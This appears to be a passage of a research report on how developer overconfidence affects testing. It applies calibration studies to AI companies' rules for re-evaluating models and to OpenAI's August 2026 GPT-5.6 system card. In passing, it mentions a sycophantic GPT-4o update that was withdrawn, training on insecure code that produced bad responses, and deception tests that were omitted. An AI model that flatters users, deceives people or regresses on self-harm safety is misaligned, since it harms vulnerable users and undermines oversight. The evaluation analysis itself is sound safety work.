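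Errors that cancel like this cannot explain why a group is overconfident on average. But errors may not cancel on two-option questions, where people choose an answer and then state a probability between 50% and 100% that it is right. Someone who is purely guessing should say 50%, so any error will be towards overconfidence. This probably accounts for some of the overconfidence about the children's drawings.

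Sorting questions by how many people got them right adds another distortion, because questions that people got wrong by chance end up in the "hard" group. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff avoided this by fixing the difficulty beforehand. They counted a question about two cities' populations as hard if the populations were similar. The hard-easy effect remained. Confidence rose only 37% as much as accuracy from the hard questions to the easy ones among untrained volunteers, and 60% as much among the specialists. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff thought one could view this as a regression effect, with confidence following difficulty less closely than accuracy does.

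Whether an overestimate comes from random error or bias makes little difference to the decision to test. Either way, anyone who relies on the "90%" in the example will skip some tests they would have run had they known the figure was 85%. The remedies differ, because averaging several engineers' independent estimates would reduce random error but would not remove a bias they all share.

### Why some experts are well calibrated

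Lichtenstein and colleagues report on rain forecasts that the US Weather Bureau collected nationwide in 1967 and 1968. For the period immediately after the forecast, the stated chances differed from how often it rained by an average of only 3 points. In a 1951 study, by contrast, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City gave probabilities of rain or snow that were mostly too high. The meteorologist Allan Murphy attributed the later results partly to years of practice with probabilities. Plous reports that expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers also show little or no overconfidence. Physicians diagnosing pneumonia, however, were substantially overconfident.

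Knowing a subject well does not seem to prevent overconfidence. Lichtenstein and colleagues gave psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about other things. The students got 76% right on both sets and were no better calibrated in their own field. More information can even make overconfidence worse. Stuart Oskamp had psychologists and students read a patient's case history in four parts and answer the same questions after each part. After the first part, they got 26% right and were 33% confident. As they read on, they became much more confident but not significantly more accurate. A developer who spends a week studying a change without testing it could also become more confident without becoming more accurate.

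According to Plous, the forecasters, bridge players and oddsmakers all get regular feedback. Forecasters answer the same question with a number every day and soon see what happened. They find out whether it rained whatever they predicted, even when they felt sure. A developer who retests only the updates that seem risky will not find out how often the others go wrong.

Training can improve calibration, but its effects may be narrow. *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) found that people became better calibrated after receiving feedback on their probability estimates. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. An engineer who has learned to predict benchmark scores may therefore be no better at predicting refusals. Knowing about overconfidence can also lead people to overcorrect, as the specialists did on the 500 questions.

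Feedback can mislead if several outcomes have the same cause. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) argued in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that people who get no feedback along the way should expect to be well calibrated only if the events are independent. Updates to a single model may not be independent. If five updates rest on one false assumption, all five may fail, and the developer will look badly overconfident because of a single mistake.

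### Software developers who got feedback and stayed overconfident

Gruschke and Jørgensen, in *Assessing Uncertainty of Software Development Effort Estimates*, tried to give software developers ideal conditions for learning. The developers estimated how long a programming task would take. They then stated the probability that the actual time would fall within 10% of their estimate, and did the same for two wider ranges. They did the task, saw at once how long it had taken, and moved on to the next. Five students did between 14 and 18 small tasks each, and ten professionals did five larger ones. These are the results for the 10% range:

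| | Mean confidence | Estimates within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Students, first five tasks | 50% | 16% |
| Students, last five tasks | 43% | 8% |
| Professionals, first three tasks | 56% | 7% |
| Professionals, last two tasks | 62% | 35% |

The students ended up as overconfident as they began. The professionals' overconfidence fell from 49 points to 27, but only because they got better at estimating. Their confidence rose a little. Looking at individuals, Gruschke and Jørgensen judged that three of the five students, and perhaps one of the ten professionals, had learned to assess their uncertainty better. They had explained the probabilities to the students as long-run frequencies, because Gigerenzer had found that this may reduce overconfidence, but the students were still far too sure of the 10% range. The students were much better calibrated on the widest range, from half to double the estimate,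 where they were 96% confident throughout and right 92% of the time at first and 88% at the end.

This is consistent with the weather forecasters' record, because forecasters make many more forecasts and five tasks give a developer little to learn from. Moore and Healy's participants did not steadily improve at estimating their scores over 18 rounds either, despite getting full feedback after each round.

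The developers also seem to have explained away some of their errors. In interviews, the students usually counted a task as a success if it overran the range by only five minutes, and often dismissed very large overruns as exceptions. The people who did best tended to compare their confidence with their record. Gruschke and Jørgensen picked out six developers who improved or were realistic by the end, and five of them had used an explicit method, such as checking how often earlier estimates had been right. Seven of the other nine relied mainly on intuition. With 15 people and no random assignment, this only suggests that an explicit method helps.

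Developers may have little reason to become more realistic. In an earlier study that Gruschke and Jørgensen describe, managers thought developers were more skilled when they gave overconfident ranges, and still thought so after learning that the ranges were overconfident.

Predicting how long a task will take is different from predicting whether a change is safe. But feedback about safety is likely to be worse than the feedback these developers had, because a model can become easier to misuse without anyone noticing, while a developer will almost certainly notice that a task took twice as long as planned.

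### When to expect overconfidence in AI developers

For routine updates that rarely weaken safety and always get a repeat evaluation, this research gives little reason to expect overconfidence, and developers may even be too cautious. It does predict overconfidence under the following conditions, which a company could check:

- Updates weaken safety more often than developers expect. The company could ask for a probability before each repeat evaluation and compare the average with the share of updates that did weaken safety.
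- The change is of an unfamiliar kind, so experience with earlier updates misleads. Developers should then be more overconfident about the first update that gives a model a new tool than about the tenth round of similar fine-tuning.
- Developers seldom learn what happened after the updates they felt sure about. To find out how often those go wrong, the company would have to retest a random sample of them.
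- Developers go by feel. The company could see whether they ever look up how often they were right the last few times they were "95% sure".
- Developers make precise claims, such as that a refusal rate will move by less than one point. If they are 90% sure of each range, about 90% of the new results should fall inside. The ranges have to allow for the fact that scores can shift even if the system has not changed.

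## Whether confidence reduces checking

A developer who underestimates the risk of a change may still run every test worth running, because a wrong estimate does not always change the decision and people may not act on their estimates.

### When overconfidence changes the decision

A test is worth running if the chance of a fault (*p*), times the chance that the test finds it (*d*), times the loss avoided (*L*), exceeds the cost (*c*). Dividing both sides by *d* × *L* gives a threshold, the chance of a fault above which the test is worth its cost:

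*t* = *c* / (*d* × *L*)

Overconfidence leads someone to skip a worthwhile test only if *t* lies between the chance they believe in and the true chance.

Suppose a fault would cost the developer $50 million, and a test costing $1 million has a 50% chance of finding it. The test is worth running if the chance of a fault is above $1 million / (0.5 × $50 million) = 4%. If the true chance is 10%, the test is worth $2.5 million on average, so the developer should run it. A developer who believes the chance is 2% values the test at $500,000 and wrongly skips it. But one who believes it is 5% values the test at $1.25 million and runs it, despite underestimating the risk by half.

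With the same loss and the same chance of detection, the decision depends on the price of the test as follows:

| Cost of the test | Threshold | Believes 10% (correct) | Believes 5% | Believes 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 0.1% | Runs it | Runs it | Runs it |
| $1 million | 4% | Runs it | Runs it | Skips it |
| $2 million | 8% | Runs it | Skips it | Skips it |
| $3 million | 12% | Skips it | Skips it | Skips it |

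Overconfidence does not affect whether a developer runs the most expensive test, which is not worth running anyway. It leads the developer to skip the cheapest test only if they put the chance of a fault below one in a thousand.

The same rule raises a problem for Panko's explanation of untested spreadsheets. His students who worked alone estimated their chance of an error at 18% on average, but it was actually 86%. Suppose that an error would cost $10,000 and that a colleague's check would find it half the time. The check is worth 0.18 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $900 by the students' estimate and $4,300 at the true error rate. Overconfidence can explain a skipped check only if the check costs between $900 and $4,300, and a few hours of a colleague's time would usually cost less than $900.

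A self-check that finds only 16% of errors is worth less, about $290 at the error rate the students estimated and $1,380 at the true rate. But anyone who sees an 18% chance of error in an important spreadsheet still has good reason to spend an hour checking it, so confidence alone may not explain why so few people do.

But people may not weigh costs and losses in this way. Panko cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's idea that people follow stopping rules, which determine how far they go in looking for errors. Someone whose rule is to stop once the work feels right may stop at 82% confidence, however large the loss from an error would be. Confidence would then matter more than the calculation suggests.

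### Paying for a second look

*A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making* (Desender, Murphy and colleagues, 2019) tested in the laboratory whether people seek more information when they feel less sure. The researchers showed people eight coloured shapes for a fifth of a second and asked whether the average colour was more red or more blue. On three quarters of the trials, people could then give up one point to see an easier version before their final answer. A right answer earned five points and a wrong one lost five, so a second look was worthwhile if it raised the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. On the other trials, people could not take a second look, and the researchers used these trials to measure confidence.

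People paid for a second look 43% of the time. They did so more often under the conditions that left them less confident, even after the researchers controlled for difficulty, accuracy and speed (*p* = 0.003). The researchers also recorded brain activity and trained a program to use it to tell high confidence from low, on trials where people could not choose a second look. On the other trials, the program predicted better than chance when people would ask to look again.

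An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers separated confidence from accuracy. In one condition the average colour was close to the borderline, and in the other the eight colours varied more. People were right about equally often in both, but they were less confident and sought more information when the colours varied more. The experiment had 20 participants, and the result held in a repeat with 50. In the 2019 experiment, people again took a second look more often when the colours varied more, but they did not report less confidence. Something other than confidence may therefore have contributed to their decision to look again.

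One person paid for a second look on 2% of trials and another on 94%, and people's average confidence did not predict how often they paid (*r* = 0.22, *p* = 0.43). With only 15 people in the analysis, the researchers could easily have missed a real relationship. Pescetelli, Hauperich and Yeung's *Confidence, advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making* also found that confidence guided people's search for information, with large differences between individuals.

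Panko's argument depends on the claim that confident people check less overall than doubtful ones. Desender and colleagues' results give much stronger support to the claim that people check more on the occasions when they feel unsure, which could be true even if confident people check as much overall as doubtful ones.

Some evidence suggests that lowering people's general confidence makes them search for more information. *The role of confidence in regulating pre-decisional information search in sample-based decisions* reports two experiments with 238 people in total. In the first, people whose feedback made their decisions look worse than they were collected significantly more information than people who got accurate feedback. A warning about errors would need to have a similar effect. But the bad feedback may also have made people try harder, and they were gathering information before a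 decision, which may differ from checking work they believed they had finished.

### Doctors and further tests

Doctors face a choice more like a developer's, since they must decide whether a diagnosis needs another test. *Bold and Wrong* describes a study in which Meyer and colleagues (2013) gave 118 American general internists four written cases, two easier and two harder. The doctors saw each case in stages, starting with the patient's history, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10 at each stage. Before they saw the decisive test results, they listed any further help they wanted, such as more tests, a second opinion or reference materials.

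The doctors diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and only 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. Higher confidence was associated with fewer requests for additional tests (*p* = 0.01). On the harder cases, the doctors asked for reference materials more often, but they generally did not ask for more tests or consultations.

This correlation is what one would expect if confidence reduces checking, but a cautious temperament might explain it by making some doctors both less sure and more inclined to test. The doctors were also describing what they would want in a hypothetical case, without having to pay for it or make a patient wait.

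The doctors were not certain either. If 6.4 out of 10 means roughly a 36% chance of being wrong, their own estimate gave them plenty of reason to want another test on the harder cases. As with the spreadsheets, we can't tell from the size of the overconfidence how many worthwhile checks it prevented.

Poor calibration may also lead people to check the wrong things. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, trainee doctors wanted to consult at least one more resource in 63% of cases, so they were often willing to seek help. But they wanted it in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that was not statistically significant. Similarly, an AI developer could run a reasonable number of tests overall and still fail to test the updates that most needed it.

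### Paying for the right answer

Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, measured what people would pay for a correct answer. University students answered 32 questions about compound growth without calculators, such as what $100 would be worth after ten periods at 10% interest (about $259).

Students earned money for their accuracy on one question, which a computer chose at random. An exact answer earned $25, and the payment fell with the square of the percentage error, reaching zero at an error of 50%. A student who ignored compounding and answered $200 would have earned $19.76, which is $5.24 less than the right answer would have earned.

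Before giving their final answers, students stated the most they would pay for the correct answer to each question. The experimenters let some students buy the answer, but only if a randomly drawn price was below their limit. Buyers paid the drawn price, not their limit, so students had no reason to understate what the answer was worth to them.

The students in the control group, who got no help, earned an average of $11.33 per question. The correct answers would therefore have been worth $13.67 on average, but students offered only $5.70 for them. On the average question, 86% of the students offered too little. The least accurate students, who most needed the answers, tended to be the most overconfident and to undervalue the answers most.

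Suppose a student had these average values on a question. At a price of $10, overconfidence would lead them to turn down an answer that was worth buying. At $5 they would still buy it, and at $15 they would be right to refuse. Prices could range from $0 to $25, so overconfidence would change the student's decision at about a third of possible prices.

This is good evidence that people undervalue correction, but weaker evidence that confidence is the reason. Levy and Tasoff inferred confidence from the offers instead of measuring it separately. They assumed that a student who offered $5.70 expected to earn $19.30 without help. Some students may have expected to earn less but made low offers because they wanted to solve the questions themselves. Levy and Tasoff point out that dislike of risk or of arithmetic would have raised the offers, so neither can explain why the offers were low.

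Reluctance to spend money is also an unlikely explanation, because students were willing to pay about $4.50 for a spreadsheet to do the calculations, and nearly half the time they offered as much for it as for the answer itself. Students who got the spreadsheet earned $11.47 per question, hardly more than those without it. Some may have been discouraged to find an unfamiliar program instead of Excel, but on average the students seem to have overrated their ability to use it.

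Overrating a safety evaluation is like overestimating *d* in the decision rule, the chance that a test finds the fault. A developer who does this may run the evaluation when it is not worth running, or rely on it when a better one is available. Overconfidence can therefore cause too much testing as well as too little.

### Professional programmers

Software projects usually devote a third or more of their effort to testing and correcting errors, even though Gruschke and Jørgensen found professional programmers far too sure of their time estimates. This suggests that confidence does not largely determine how much people test.

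Panko attributes this partly to feedback. Teams that inspect code report the errors after each inspection, so programmers keep seeing why testing is worthwhile. Organisations also rarely require anyone to test a spreadsheet, so the amount of testing may depend more on company rules than on what individuals believe.

The comparison suggests that overconfident people can do a lot of testing when it is part of the job. It does not show that confidence has no effect, because programmers who are too sure how long a task will take may still doubt that their code is right, especially after years of failed tests.

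Programmers may test much less when the choice is their own. In *Developer Testing in the IDE*, Beller, Gousios and colleagues (2019) recorded the work of 2,443 developers in their code editors over two and a half years. In projects with tests that could be run in the editor, developers ran at least one test in only 8% of working sessions. Waiting time is unlikely to have deterred them, since half of all test runs finished within about half a second and three quarters within five seconds.

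Suppose that a missed fault takes an hour to fix later and that a five-second test would find it half the time. Running the test saves time on average if the chance of a fault is above 5 / (0.5 × 3,600), or about 0.3%, so skipping it makes sense only if the developer is almost certain that nothing is wrong. The test runs failed 57% of the time, although developers may mostly have run tests when they expected trouble or were already fixing something.

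Developers also did not reliably run more tests after changing more of the program (the correlation was 0.39). Beller and colleagues suggest that developers often think "this change cannot possibly break the tests". This explanation for not repeating tests after a change is very close to the one Panko proposed for spreadsheets.

But developers may have left the testing to a server. Many teams have one that runs the tests when a developer submits a change, and Beller and colleagues did not count those runs. Developers on one project relied on the server because running the tests made their own computers unusable, and the project accepted a change only if it passed. A developer on such a project loses little by not running the tests before submitting, whether or not they are confident in the change.

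The developers also overestimated how much they tested. On average, they thought that tests took up 49% of their time on a project, but the recordings showed 28%. (This covers reading and writing tests, not waiting for them to run.) Beller and colleagues had tried to attract developers who were interested in testing, so other developers may test even less. People who think they have tested thoroughly have less reason to continue, even if they have realistic doubts about their code. The gap also gives us less reason to trust surveys that ask developers how often they test.

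### Risk blindness, rewards and denial

In his later work on risk blindness (people's unawareness of their own errors), Panko cites a study of drivers approaching children who wanted to cross the road. Fewer than 10% of the drivers took any action, and those who did acted too late to have helped if the children had stepped out. In another study, drivers who did not know a road slowed down before a blind bend, while those who knew it approached too fast to avoid an accident.

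The possibility of an accident may not have occurred to these drivers at all, which is different from thinking it unlikely. Something similar could explain why people who admit to an 18% chance of error do not check their spreadsheets. They give that figure when an experimenter asks for it, but they may not think about errors at work, where nobody asks.

Panko suggests that people who say their spreadsheet is free of errors may be answering an easier question rather than making a reasoned estimate of the risk. To illustrate this, Panko borrows an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. People tend to say that the ball costs 10 cents because they just subtract $1 from $1.10, but the right answer is 5 cents.

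Another possibility is that people skip tests because they usually benefit from it. Panko draws on research in which drivers learned to speed because speeding saved time and rarely caused an accident. Likewise, people who skip a check always finish earlier and avoid a tedious job, but only occasionally suffer for it.

Suppose 10% of a developer's updates contain a fault and the developer learns of one fault in five. Each time it skips a test, there is a 2% chance that it later learns of a fault in that update. After 20 skipped tests, an average of two updates would be faulty, but the developer would have a 67% chance (0.98^20) of having learned of no faults.

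Near misses may not correct overconfidence. In a ship simulator, skilled watch officers repeatedly came dangerously close to other vessels, and avoiding a collision made them more confident in their skill. On this account, people become confident partly because they have taken risks without having an accident. That confidence could then encourage them to skip more tests, but it would not explain why they started skipping them.

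People in denial trust their work because they want to avoid testing it, so their reluctance to test causes their confidence. Panko points to research on people with terminal illnesses, many of whom deny how serious their condition is or that they need to act. He suggests that people find it hard to think about very unpleasant tasks, and testing a spreadsheet takes long, effortful attention.

His evidence for this is weak. It comes from the experiment by Reithel and colleagues, in which people trusted the long, well-formatted spreadsheet most but had no special confidence in the long, badly formatted one, which was surely no easier to test. Denial also doesn't seem to explain Desender and colleagues' results. They measured confidence on trials where nobody could take a second look, so people had no check to avoid, yet their confidence still predicted how often they would pay for a second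 look on other trials.

A company could help distinguish these accounts by changing one thing at a time. If developers test too little because they underestimate the risk, showing them how often similar updates have failed should make them test more. If the risk does not occur to them, asking for a probability before each release might help even if their answers are too low. Making tests less tedious should increase testing on almost any account, but if developers are in denial, less tedious tests should also make them less confident, since they would no longer need an excuse for not testing.

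Goo's feedback experiment with spreadsheets came closest to the first of these trials, but errors did not fall significantly, and it is hard to tell why. Participants may have checked no more than before, or they may have checked more but found little, like the students in *Hitting the Wall*.

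## What AI developers test again after a change, and what they skip

Most of the rules that apply to AI companies require new tests only after big enough changes, and largely let the company decide which changes qualify. Overconfidence can affect that decision, but it would have little effect if the rules fixed when tests must be repeated.

### When OpenAI's own rules require a new test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses AI dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" would significantly increase existing dangers, and OpenAI requires stronger protections for it. A model that reaches "Critical" could create a new kind of danger, and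 OpenAI would halt its development until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's policy covers any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. It also includes significant changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if those changes mean the earlier findings no longer apply. Incremental updates and distilled models count if they have "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Every covered model must go through automated tests before release.

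The condition on incremental updates is circular. The policy requires a test only if an update has made the model unexpectedly capable, but nobody can tell whether it has without testing the model. A developer who expects no increase, and so runs no test, may never learn of one.

Running a quick benchmark after every update would largely solve this. If 2% of updates caused an unexpected jump in a dangerous capability and the benchmark detected four out of five of those jumps, one update in 250 would have an unnoticed jump, compared with one in 50 without testing. But the benchmark helps only if its score rises with the dangerous capability. A model might get better at breaking into computers without scoring higher on a test of general knowledge.

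The condition also concerns only capability, so an update that made a model refuse fewer dangerous requests without changing its skills would not meet it. OpenAI does promise to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working, but this depends on someone looking for that evidence.

A footnote makes an exception for models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from a model below a High threshold. These models "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. It is unclear whether "safety measures" includes tests. If it does, OpenAI can rely on the earlier test results by default.

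The exception covers less than it did when OpenAI published this version of the policy in April 2025. OpenAI said then that none of its models could yet pose severe risks. By August 2026 it was treating its GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and cybersecurity, so for those models the exception could apply only to self-improvement. The system card from that month still links to the April 2025 version.

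A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the policy covers a model when this is unclear, so any single engineer's confidence should matter less. But the group may have to rely on the engineers' account of what they changed, and could share their optimism.

### Fixed triggers and judgement

Several companies have used triggers that need less judgement. The first version of OpenAI's policy, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. (Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.) In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test again after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required new tests after a fourfold increase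 or six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements. The South Korean company Naver planned to test every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold.

A time limit avoids the circularity, because even a developer who is certain that nothing has changed has to test when the three months are up. But a harmful update in the first week could go untested until the end of the period.

Later rules depend more on judgement. OpenAI dropped the compute multiple. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework calls for a further risk assessment if an updated model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Anthropic skipped its expert biological tests for Opus 5 in July 2026 because it judged that the model did not go beyond an existing one.

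OpenAI points out that advances in reasoning can now produce new capabilities with less training than before, so a rule that counts only compute would miss some important gains. That is a good reason to move away from compute, but judging whether an update has made a meaningful difference depends more on the developer's own view of the update.

### What the law requires

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to comply with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). OpenAI has to keep a risk report for each model that falls under the EU's AI Act. It says it will reassess the risks and update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". Its examples are further training that materially changes what the model can do,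 new uses or integrations that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident.

OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary in three cases:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code's criteria.

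The first exception can be circular in the same way as OpenAI's policy, because someone has to establish that capabilities have not changed. The second does not depend on how risky the current model is. It could apply often at a company that releases models every few months, and the older model may stay in use after its successor comes out.

OpenAI also describes "lighter-touch" evaluations for when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have changed. These could serve as the low-effort test that the circular rule needs, but OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run them.

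California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. It leaves it to large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A company may therefore sincerely, and perhaps overconfidently, believe that an update is minor and conclude that it does not need to publish a new report. As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law.

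### What OpenAI repeated in August 2026

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in everyday ChatGPT chats with new versions of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) is the system card for this update. OpenAI had already updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June. The July versions of Sol and Luna stayed in use in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and in ChatGPT Work, so anyone reading a test result for "GPT-5.6 Sol" would need to know which month's version it referred to.

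OpenAI repeated many tests. It checked how the new models respond to requests for forbidden content, how they treat teenagers and people in distress, how well they resist manipulation, and how often they state falsehoods. It also tested for dangerous skills in biology and cybersecurity. In the card, OpenAI gives updated scores for older models and warns against comparing the results with scores in earlier cards, because it has changed its policies, questions and grading over time. This makes readers less likely to mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

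Some scores fell in the repeated tests. On difficult examples based on real conversations, the share of responses that complied with OpenAI's policy fell from 0.827 for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 0.765 for Sol in the gore category, and from 0.970 to 0.914 in the sexual content category. OpenAI found both declines statistically significant. It added a safeguard outside the model to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users.

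On most of the other content tests, OpenAI calls Sol "comparable" to its predecessor, meaning that the difference was not statistically significant. But some of these tests may have too few examples to detect anything but a large difference. On the extremism test, the six models in the card scored 0.906, 0.925 or 0.943, which match 48, 49 and 50 right answers out of 53. If the test does have 53 examples, Sol failed five and its predecessor failed three. Sol would have had to fail about ten, roughly three times as many as its predecessor, before the difference became statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

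The new tests of how models treat teenagers have a similar problem. The score for eating disorders rose from 0.635 with the June model to 0.808 with Sol, but OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences on these tests. A test that cannot confirm an improvement this large would probably also miss an equally large decline. In the decision rule, these tests have a low *d*, the chance of detecting a fault, so passing them again should not reassure a developer much.

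OpenAI ran all its safety tests at the lowest reasoning effort, to match the vast majority of use, and tested dangerous capabilities at the highest. The update also gave paying users a slider for how much effort Sol puts into an answer, so the safety results may not hold for people who turn it up.

### The decline in the self-harm score

The largest safety decline that OpenAI reports was in long conversations about self-harm, in which a simulated user tries to draw the model into bad responses and adapts to what it says. The share of the model's messages that complied with OpenAI's policy fell from 96.7% for the June model to 90.1% for Sol, so the share that broke the policy tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. The decline was statistically significant.

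Scores on the other self-harm tests barely changed. Sol scored 0.934 on the test that scores only a final response, against 0.937 for the June model. The scores were 0.987 against 0.977 on the teenage version and 0.923 against 0.938 on the version with images. If OpenAI had repeated only those three tests, it would have had little reason to suspect a problem, so the choice of tests in a partial repeat can matter more than the number.

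The June model that Sol replaced was also an unusually high baseline. GPT-5.5 Instant originally scored 0.839 on the long conversations, and 0.852 after the May update. Sol scored lower than the June model but higher than both of these versions, which people had been using shortly before.

OpenAI released Sol, explaining that its online experiments had not shown an increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. In an online experiment, a company tries a new version on some real users before releasing it to everyone. OpenAI says it will keep monitoring Sol after launch and investigate why the experiments disagree with its other evidence.

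Both results could be correct, because Sol may be worse in the hardest conversations without being noticeably worse on average. OpenAI built the simulated conversations to be difficult and says their error rates do not represent ordinary use. But the test is meant to protect the people having those difficult conversations, and an average over all users could easily hide what happens to them.

The online result is more reassuring if the experiment was large. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a bad response and the new model triples that rate, 10,000 conversations on each model would be expected to produce one bad response from the old model and three from the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. With a million conversations on each, the expected numbers are 100 and 300, and the increase would be obvious. OpenAI has enough users to run the larger experiment, but the card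 does not include the number of conversations or how OpenAI identified the bad responses. Online experiments had also looked good before the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew within days in April 2025.

OpenAI repeated the evaluation, found a decline and published it. It still had to decide which of the conflicting results to believe, and a developer already confident in the new model would find it easier to believe the reassuring one. The card does not show whether confidence influenced OpenAI's decision. OpenAI could have guarded against this by finding out why the results disagreed before releasing the model to everyone.

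### What OpenAI left out, and why

The card also describes tests that OpenAI did not run, or did not run on the final models. These are the main omissions:

| What OpenAI left out | Reason it gave | Does the reason rest on OpenAI's judgement of its own work? |
|---|---|---|
| One biology test | The result could not change the decision | No, it follows from the decision rule |
| Self-improvement tests | Sol scored about the same as the July version on other tests | Partly, since OpenAI has to judge that those tests are a good guide |
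| Cyber tests on the final models | No new cyber training after the versions it tested | Largely, since OpenAI has to judge what its other training did |
| Six of 40 challenges in a hacking test | Technical problems with running them | No |
| Two simulated network attacks | Too easy for current models | No |

#### The biology test

OpenAI has three tests that would indicate a Critical capability in biology, and a model has to exceed the threshold on at least two of them. Sol had already fallen far short on two. It scored 5.27% on predicting which proteins bind to a target, against a threshold of 30%, and 12.55% on designing DNA sequences, against a threshold of 90%. The third test asks a model to predict how well variants of a virus's outer shell can package genetic material. Even a perfect score on it would have put Sol above the threshold on only one of the three tests.

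The third test could not have changed that decision, which followed from two new results and a counting rule. Skipping it therefore did not require confidence about how the update had affected the model, and it was not under-testing by OpenAI's own standard.

But OpenAI chose the rule, and it left out the test on which the July version of Sol had come closest to the threshold of 0.600, with a score of 0.529. A new result would have indicated how quickly the models were approaching the threshold. It could also have affected the decision if OpenAI had not relied on a majority, since the *Preparedness Framework* calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The card concludes that neither model is Critical but gives scores on the other two tests only for Sol. Luna is smaller and probably less capable, so the conclusion is plausible, but the published scores only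 partly test it.

#### The self-improvement tests

OpenAI ran no self-improvement tests on the August models. It explains that Sol had similar capabilities to the July version "across several intelligence evaluations", and that the July version had been below the High threshold. OpenAI therefore carried over the July result, with some new evidence from different tests of the updated model.

The inference is stronger the further the July version was below the threshold. In an invented example, the threshold is 60 points and updates like this one usually change the score by about five. If the July version scored 40, the August version is very unlikely to have crossed the threshold, but if it scored 57, an ordinary change could be enough. The August card does not give the July version's actual distance from the threshold, name the intelligence evaluations or include a separate reason for Luna.

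OpenAI could have given a better reason. Its policy mainly requires tighter security for a model that reaches High in self-improvement, and the August models already needed security of that standard because they were High in biology and cybersecurity. A result above the High threshold would therefore have required little or nothing new, unless it was high enough to suggest a Critical capability. The public would still have learned something important from a High result, which is that OpenAI's models had begun to speed up AI research considerably.

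#### The cyber tests

OpenAI ran its cyber tests on "near-final, representative checkpoints", which are copies of the models from shortly before training ended. OpenAI says it did no later training designed to improve cyber capabilities, and it can check this in its own records. But to apply the results to the final models, it also has to assume that later training for other purposes did not affect those capabilities, which is a judgement about the effects of its own work.

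Training can have unintended effects, as in the experiments where training on insecure code led to bad responses on unrelated subjects. More ordinary training could also matter, for instance if practice at following long instructions made a model better at carrying out long attacks. But little training remains after a near-final checkpoint, so the assumption that its test results hold for the final model may well be right. OpenAI could check this by running the same tests on both the checkpoint and the final model for a few updates and publishing how often the results differ.

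The checkpoint results also have gaps. OpenAI already treats both models as High in cybersecurity, so the important question is whether they have reached Critical. OpenAI concludes that they have not, because their measured capabilities are similar to those of the July models. But the card reports no results for the one test it lists for the Critical threshold, VulnLMP, which checks whether a model can find flaws in widely used software and turn them into working attacks. It also reports none for the three harder tests it lists for information.

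The results it does report come from other tests. Sol scored 97.06% on a set of hacking challenges, which leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher. It succeeded in 10 of 12 simulated attacks on computer networks, while GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded in 12 of 13. These results fit OpenAI's conclusion, but an outsider cannot tell from them how close the models are to Critical.

#### Omissions without a reason

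The card does not explain some of the gaps. One of the 13 simulated attacks has no result for Sol. The card also includes no tests of whether the models deceive people, although OpenAI ran such tests on GPT-5.4 Thinking earlier in the year. OpenAI used them then "primarily as a check for potentially concerning regressions", so they seem suitable for an update. OpenAI also refers readers to the July card for the performance of its monitors for biological misuse. The monitors are separate from the model, but dangerous answers could become easier or harder to catch if the model words them differently.

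#### Whose confidence matters

OpenAI's reason for not repeating the cyber tests comes closest to Panko's explanation of untested spreadsheets, because OpenAI trusts its own knowledge of what it did to the models after testing them. But OpenAI had just tested almost the same models, whereas Panko's spreadsheets had not been tested. The card also does not show that OpenAI was overconfident, which would require comparing the tested models with the final ones.

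The tests that OpenAI gave a reason for skipping were all in areas that the *Preparedness Framework* covers. OpenAI repeated nearly all its tests of ordinary conversations, although that policy does not cover them. Cost could explain the difference. A program can grade thousands of short answers cheaply, but the network attack tests require a model to plan and carry out a long operation, and OpenAI gives it 16 attempts at each. Pressure to release quickly could have the same effect. OpenAI's stated reasons include neither, so they may be incomplete.

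### Two other updates

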